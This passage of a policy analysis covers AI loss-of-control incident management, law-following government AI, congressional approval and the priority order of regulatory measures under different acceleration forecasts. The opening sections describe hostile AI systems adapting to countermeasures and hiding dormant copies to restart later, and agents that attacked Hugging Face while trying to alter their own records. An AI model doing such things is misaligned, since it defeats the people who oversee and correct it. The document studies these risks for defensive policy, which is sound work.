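Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. In an accident, for instance, interacting agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Breaking the connection between the agents should end such an accident, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. A system working against human control would adapt to each countermeasure, so people would have to authorise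 progressively stronger steps.

| Severity | Accident | Hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic shutdown, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Turning off power and factories, despite catastrophic harm |

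It may be hard to tell an accident from a hostile system in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to understand a test, but they also tried to alter their own records. Class 0 circuit breakers are sensible in either case because they cause little disruption and are easy to reset. A government would need much stronger evidence before cutting off electricity, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, partly so that leaders would be willing to order one if necessary.

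He would lift the restrictions only after responders had removed the threat. After an accident, they might only need to disable the channel the agents used to coordinate, but a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once the network came back. Responders can't prove that no copies remain, so a plan needs a realistic standard, such as a set period of clean searches followed by a gradual restart.

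In the water company example, the conditions could be simpler. The company might regain full use of the model once it has blocked the dangerous ability and outside testers have failed to get around the block. The emergency order should also expire on a fixed date unless the legislature or a court renews it. Without that limit, a government could keep a rival's service or an opposition group's computers offline long after the danger has passed.

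### Government without human cooperation

A government that misuses its power usually needs many people to help. For example, US law bars a president from requesting a tax audit of a particular person. If he did so anyway, staff would have to open the file and examine the accounts, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of his legal protections. An AI system has no career to lose and cannot be sent to prison, and one obedient system could eventually do the work of a whole department. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could therefore make it easier to seize or consolidate power.

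One proposed safeguard is law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. It should refuse a president's order to audit his critics. But the president might instead order audits of everyone who had donated to certain charities, knowing that most of his critics were among the donors. That order could appear lawful, and the Institute for Law & AI accepts that clever systems will be good at finding gaps in the law. An agency that controlled the model could also retrain it to stop refusing, so someone outside the agency would need to test the version in use.

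The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to prohibit the use of AI in certain high-risk government work until Congress has approved the particular system. This work could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The president would submit a description of the system with its test results, users and safeguards, and Congress would approve or reject the system by ordinary legislation. Officials who deliberately broke the rule, and vendors who helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties. Testing and narrow AI tools would not need separate approval.

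Requiring Congress to approve the executive branch's AI systems would resemble the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, and it would let Congress judge a real system instead of trying to foresee every misuse. But a vote is a weak check if the president's party controls Congress and supports the abuse. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that gridlock could also block useful systems. It proposes a new congressional office with technical experts, including separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that members wouldn't have to rely on the executive's account.

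Approval could also take so long that the model was out of date before officials could use it. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting Congress authorise some updates in advance, such as security fixes. Replacing the whole model is riskier, because the new one might behave differently. Congress could approve the purpose, the users and a set of tests, then allow any new model once an independent body confirmed that it had passed those tests.

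Chan and colleagues also want courts, legislatures and civil society to have AI tools. If police used AI to prepare 10,000 warrant applications in a week, a judge with two clerks could not read them properly. A comparable system could flag copied evidence or an unusual number of applications against one political group. Defence lawyers and journalists could use similar tools to document abuses. But these tools depend on access to government records, and the public version of a model might be much weaker than the government's. The right to see the records would probably help more than a slightly better model.

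### The cost of adopting AI slowly

A government that adopts AI slowly may be unable to respond to people who use it quickly. If AI agents attacked 500 hospitals overnight, a small team of analysts reading reports one at a time would still be sorting the reports when the attack ended. The government might then have to ask an AI company to run the response, which would give the company a great deal of power without any vote. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to find safe ways of using AI in their own work, and the Institute for Law & AI agrees that the United States needs ambitious deployment.

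This argument is strong for repairing software, tracking disease and paying benefits, where delay can cost lives and a misused system has limited power over people. It is weaker for choosing whom to investigate or prosecute, because those decisions can usually wait for a person. Some emergency work falls between the two. For example, an agency might need AI to search private internet traffic for the computers behind the hospital attack, but it could later use the same tool to track protesters. Congress could examine such a tool before any attack, approve it only for declared emergencies, and require a record of every search so that a court could inspect how it was used.

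## Which questions come first for a policymaker

A legislature has limited time and few staff who understand AI, so it can't start every useful measure at once. Some measures take years to work and others can take effect within weeks, so the one with the strongest arguments behind it isn't always the most urgent.

### Four tests for the order

One test of which questions come first is how long each measure takes to work. According to a Department of Energy review cited by IFP, a new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. A government that wants more electricity for data centres in 2036 has to start now, but it can publish a statement on competition law within weeks.

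Another test is whether a government can undo the harm from waiting. If Congress passes a reporting law a year late, it loses a year of reports. But if a company takes an extra year to secure its model weights, a thief may already have them, and no later law will get them back.

A measure's priority also depends on how many other measures rely on it. For example, a limit on the pace of research achieves little until someone outside the company can check whether the company is keeping to it.

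Finally, a government should ask whether it would want the measure even if AI progress never accelerated. It would clearly still want secure hospital computers, but it would have little reason to want a treaty on automated research.

IFP has published five criteria for near-term measures, which overlap only partly with these tests. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
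- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies

The five criteria help a government decide which measures are acceptable but not which to start first, because none covers lead times or dependencies. The cost criterion amounts to whether a measure is worth having without acceleration. The criterion on irreversible harm concerns the danger a measure addresses, not the consequences of starting late. The other three are about good design. Research on verification, for example, meets all five criteria but would be no use to negotiators if it began four years too late.

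### What five groups would do first

The table compares published priorities. Dean Ball's come from two essays in Hyperdimensional, written in February and November 2026.

| Source | What to do first | What it leaves out or open | Belief about acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues (CSET) | Get better information about automation | Limits on pace, competition law, verification | An intelligence explosion is possible, but new data may not show how likely it is |
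| IFP | Disclosure, a stronger CAISI, verification research, better defences | A power to order a company to stop | Full automation may be close, but might only sustain the current rate of progress |
| Chan and colleagues | Visibility, ways to constrain research, and preparation, all urgently | Export controls, competition law, a ranking of the measures | An explosion could begin soon and would outpace normal policymaking |
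| Sarma and colleagues (RAND) | Options that work at many speeds; research agents are already a security problem | How much AI speeds up research | Progress could outrun institutions, but the evidence on speed is poor |
| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Audits of companies' own safety plans, later also embedded evaluators | Detailed government standards | Faster progress is likely, but there is little sign of research without people |

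Beliefs about speed explain some of these differences. The CSET workshop favoured better information because its participants disagreed about speed. Chan and colleagues expect that it will be too late to act once an explosion begins. They warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards "can take years to establish", so they want governments to prepare constraints in advance.

But Ball takes rapid progress almost as seriously. In February he thought superintelligence could plausibly arrive between a few months and two years after automated research began in earnest. He still opposed government standards, both because he doubted officials and because he expected advanced AI to change which standards were possible or desirable. Much of his disagreement with Chan and colleagues is about what governments do well, so more evidence of acceleration would probably not resolve it.

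The groups also disagree about whether the law should require companies to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on automation. IFP wants companies to publish such figures but opposes making them do so, and would reserve legal mandates for information about managing risk. Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants with government experience valued the information companies already shared informally. Strict rules could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear, which is a real drawback, but informal sharing is least reliable when a company has something embarrassing to hide.

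### How long each decision could take

Forecasts of full automation differ by years. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously, and OpenAI aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. A simple METR model cited by IFP projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said that agents might match people on months-long research projects "in under a decade", or by 2035. That was a loose upper bound, and Chan and colleagues now cite extrapolations to mid-2028 for projects of that length, but 2035 is still useful as a late date for planning.

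For each of six decisions, the next table adds the lead times of a quick and a slow precedent to a start date of January 2027. A new US Congress begins then, and most bills the old one hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced.

| Decision | Quick precedent | Slow precedent | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover internal use | California's SB 53: 12 months from introduction to effect | New York's RAISE Act: 22 months | January to November 2028 |
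| Give an overseer staff and powers | Britain's AI taskforce: 13 months from announcement to first published tests, without legal powers | EU AI Act: 64 months from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | February 2028 to May 2032 |
| Set security standards | US Cybersecurity Framework: 12 months to a voluntary text | Pentagon's rules for suppliers: 70 months from first version to first use in contracts | January 2028 to November 2032 |
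| Measure research compute | 2023 executive order on AI: 3 months to start requiring reports on training runs | US greenhouse gas reporting: 45 months from mandate to first reports | April 2027 to October 2030 |
| Settle the legality of joint slowdowns | COVID-19 projects: a promised answer from the antitrust agencies within 7 days | Sharing of cyber threats: 49 months from an early bill to a law with an antitrust exemption | January 2027 to February 2031 |
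| Develop verification | Project Vela: 49 months from assignment to first satellites | Threshold Test Ban Treaty: 197 months from signature to entry into force with agreed checks | February 2031 to June 2043 |

Single cases like these give only a rough idea of lead times, and the quick ones often achieved less. The British taskforce couldn't compel anyone, and the Cybersecurity Framework was voluntary. SB 53 looks fast partly because it followed a more ambitious bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction, the state took 23 months. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before a proposed rule on regular reporting had taken effect.

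A crisis can make governments act faster. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and by April 2003, 16 months later, the Securities and Exchange Commission had declared the new board for inspecting auditors ready to operate. That was a quarter of the time the EU needed. A serious AI incident might prompt similarly fast action, but the new powers would arrive after the harm.

If full automation comes in March 2028, a government that starts in January 2027 and moves as fast as the quick precedents could by then have a law on internal use, a team of testers and voluntary security guidelines. It would not have mature verification, and it probably would not have an overseer with strong legal powers.

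The 2032 forecast also leaves little time. At the pace of the slow precedents, legal powers would arrive in May of that year and binding security rules in November, so a policymaker who thinks the company forecasts are far too early still has a reason to start on both now. Only the 2035 date leaves time to start most of the six a few years later, though a treaty as slow as the test ban would still miss that date.

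### How the order changes with the forecast

This table ranks the claim that each decision has on officials' time. A low rank doesn't mean waiting for everything above it to finish.

| Decision | Pace unknown | Mild acceleration | Compute is the bottleneck | Full automation within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overseer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
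| Verification research | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Research compute | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Joint slowdowns | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

When nobody knows how fast AI research will accelerate, coverage of internal use comes first because other measures depend on it. An overseer, for example, can't examine a model it doesn't know about. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that internal agents can already harm outsiders, so the law would be worth having even if AI research didn't accelerate. The overseer comes next, partly because IFP also wants CAISI to help write the security guidelines and lead the verification work. Congress could fund its staff quickly and start work on its powers at the same time, since those take longer to establish.

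Security ranks above verification because the theft of model weights can't be reversed. Verification takes the longest, which would normally put it near the top, but it is useful mainly if governments decide they want an agreement. Funding for verification research can still start at once, because grants need little of officials' attention and commit nobody to a treaty.

#### If acceleration is mild

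IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Hyperdimensional reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were sceptical of METR's finding of a twofold pace at Anthropic. Critics pointed to the redactions or to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls recursive self-improvement speculative and notes that the estimate came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because METR reached its own conclusions and had seen the redacted material.

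Security becomes a higher priority in this case, since foreign spies will want frontier models however fast AI progresses. Legislators could first give the overseer staff and let it check companies' safety plans, as Ball suggests, then take more time to decide its other powers. A joint slowdown would have little purpose.

#### If compute is the bottleneck

If a shortage of chips for experiments limits automated research, a government can estimate how fast a company's research could go by measuring its research compute. Measuring research compute therefore moves up to second priority. Coverage of internal use stays first, because total chip-hours don't show what the agents are allowed to do.

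Security becomes a lower priority, because a thief with few chips could run the stolen AI researchers but test few of their ideas. This reasoning doesn't apply to a state with a large chip supply. Verification keeps the same priority but becomes more promising, because large experiments are harder to hide than a few thousand agents.

#### If the change comes within a year

Anthropic itself has given this forecast some support. Hyperdimensional quotes an amended share filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Experts have also recently predicted too little acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

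With 12 months left, a government would have to rely mostly on powers it already has. It could lend experts from other agencies to CAISI and hold Anthropic and OpenAI to their promise to admit evaluators. Toner and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act as a way to make companies share information privately. The US government has used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, so it can act against a particular model within weeks.

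The legality of joint slowdowns moves from last to second, because a quick letter from the Justice Department might let the leading companies stop together before any law could force them to. The overseer ranks higher because the companies would still need evaluators to confirm that everyone had stopped. A new law on internal use would probably come too late, and verification research almost certainly would, so inspections and spying would have to replace that research.

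### What could wait, and for which evidence

Some decisions would benefit from a delay, provided the government says what it is waiting for. One is where to set a threshold for research compute. Officials first need company data on experiment sizes and research spending, which would show whether compute is a bottleneck. Toner and colleagues also suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed by AI with the compute used for those designed by people, which would show how far a company's leaders trust AI's judgement. Officials shouldn't delay collecting these figures, because the threshold depends on them.

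Congress could wait to pass an antitrust exemption until several companies have taken a specific plan to the Justice Department. If a favourable letter from the department is enough for them to go ahead, they don't need the exemption. If they still hold back because they fear private lawsuits, the case for an exemption becomes much stronger.

Compulsory security at the highest levels could wait for the results of trials, which should themselves start soon.

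Policymakers need evidence that the acceleration is continuing and that AI is causing it before they set strict limits on the pace of research. Staff surveys won't provide that evidence. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Outside assessments at several companies, repeated every few months with the same method, would be far more convincing.

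Even good measurements may come late. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks in levels, from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research strategy. In January they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that data on them might not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest tracking how quickly AI advances through the lower levels. A legislature could therefore write limits now that take effect once AI can reliably conduct experiments and has begun to propose good ones. If it waited for proof that AI could set a research strategy, it would start drafting at about the time the limits were needed.
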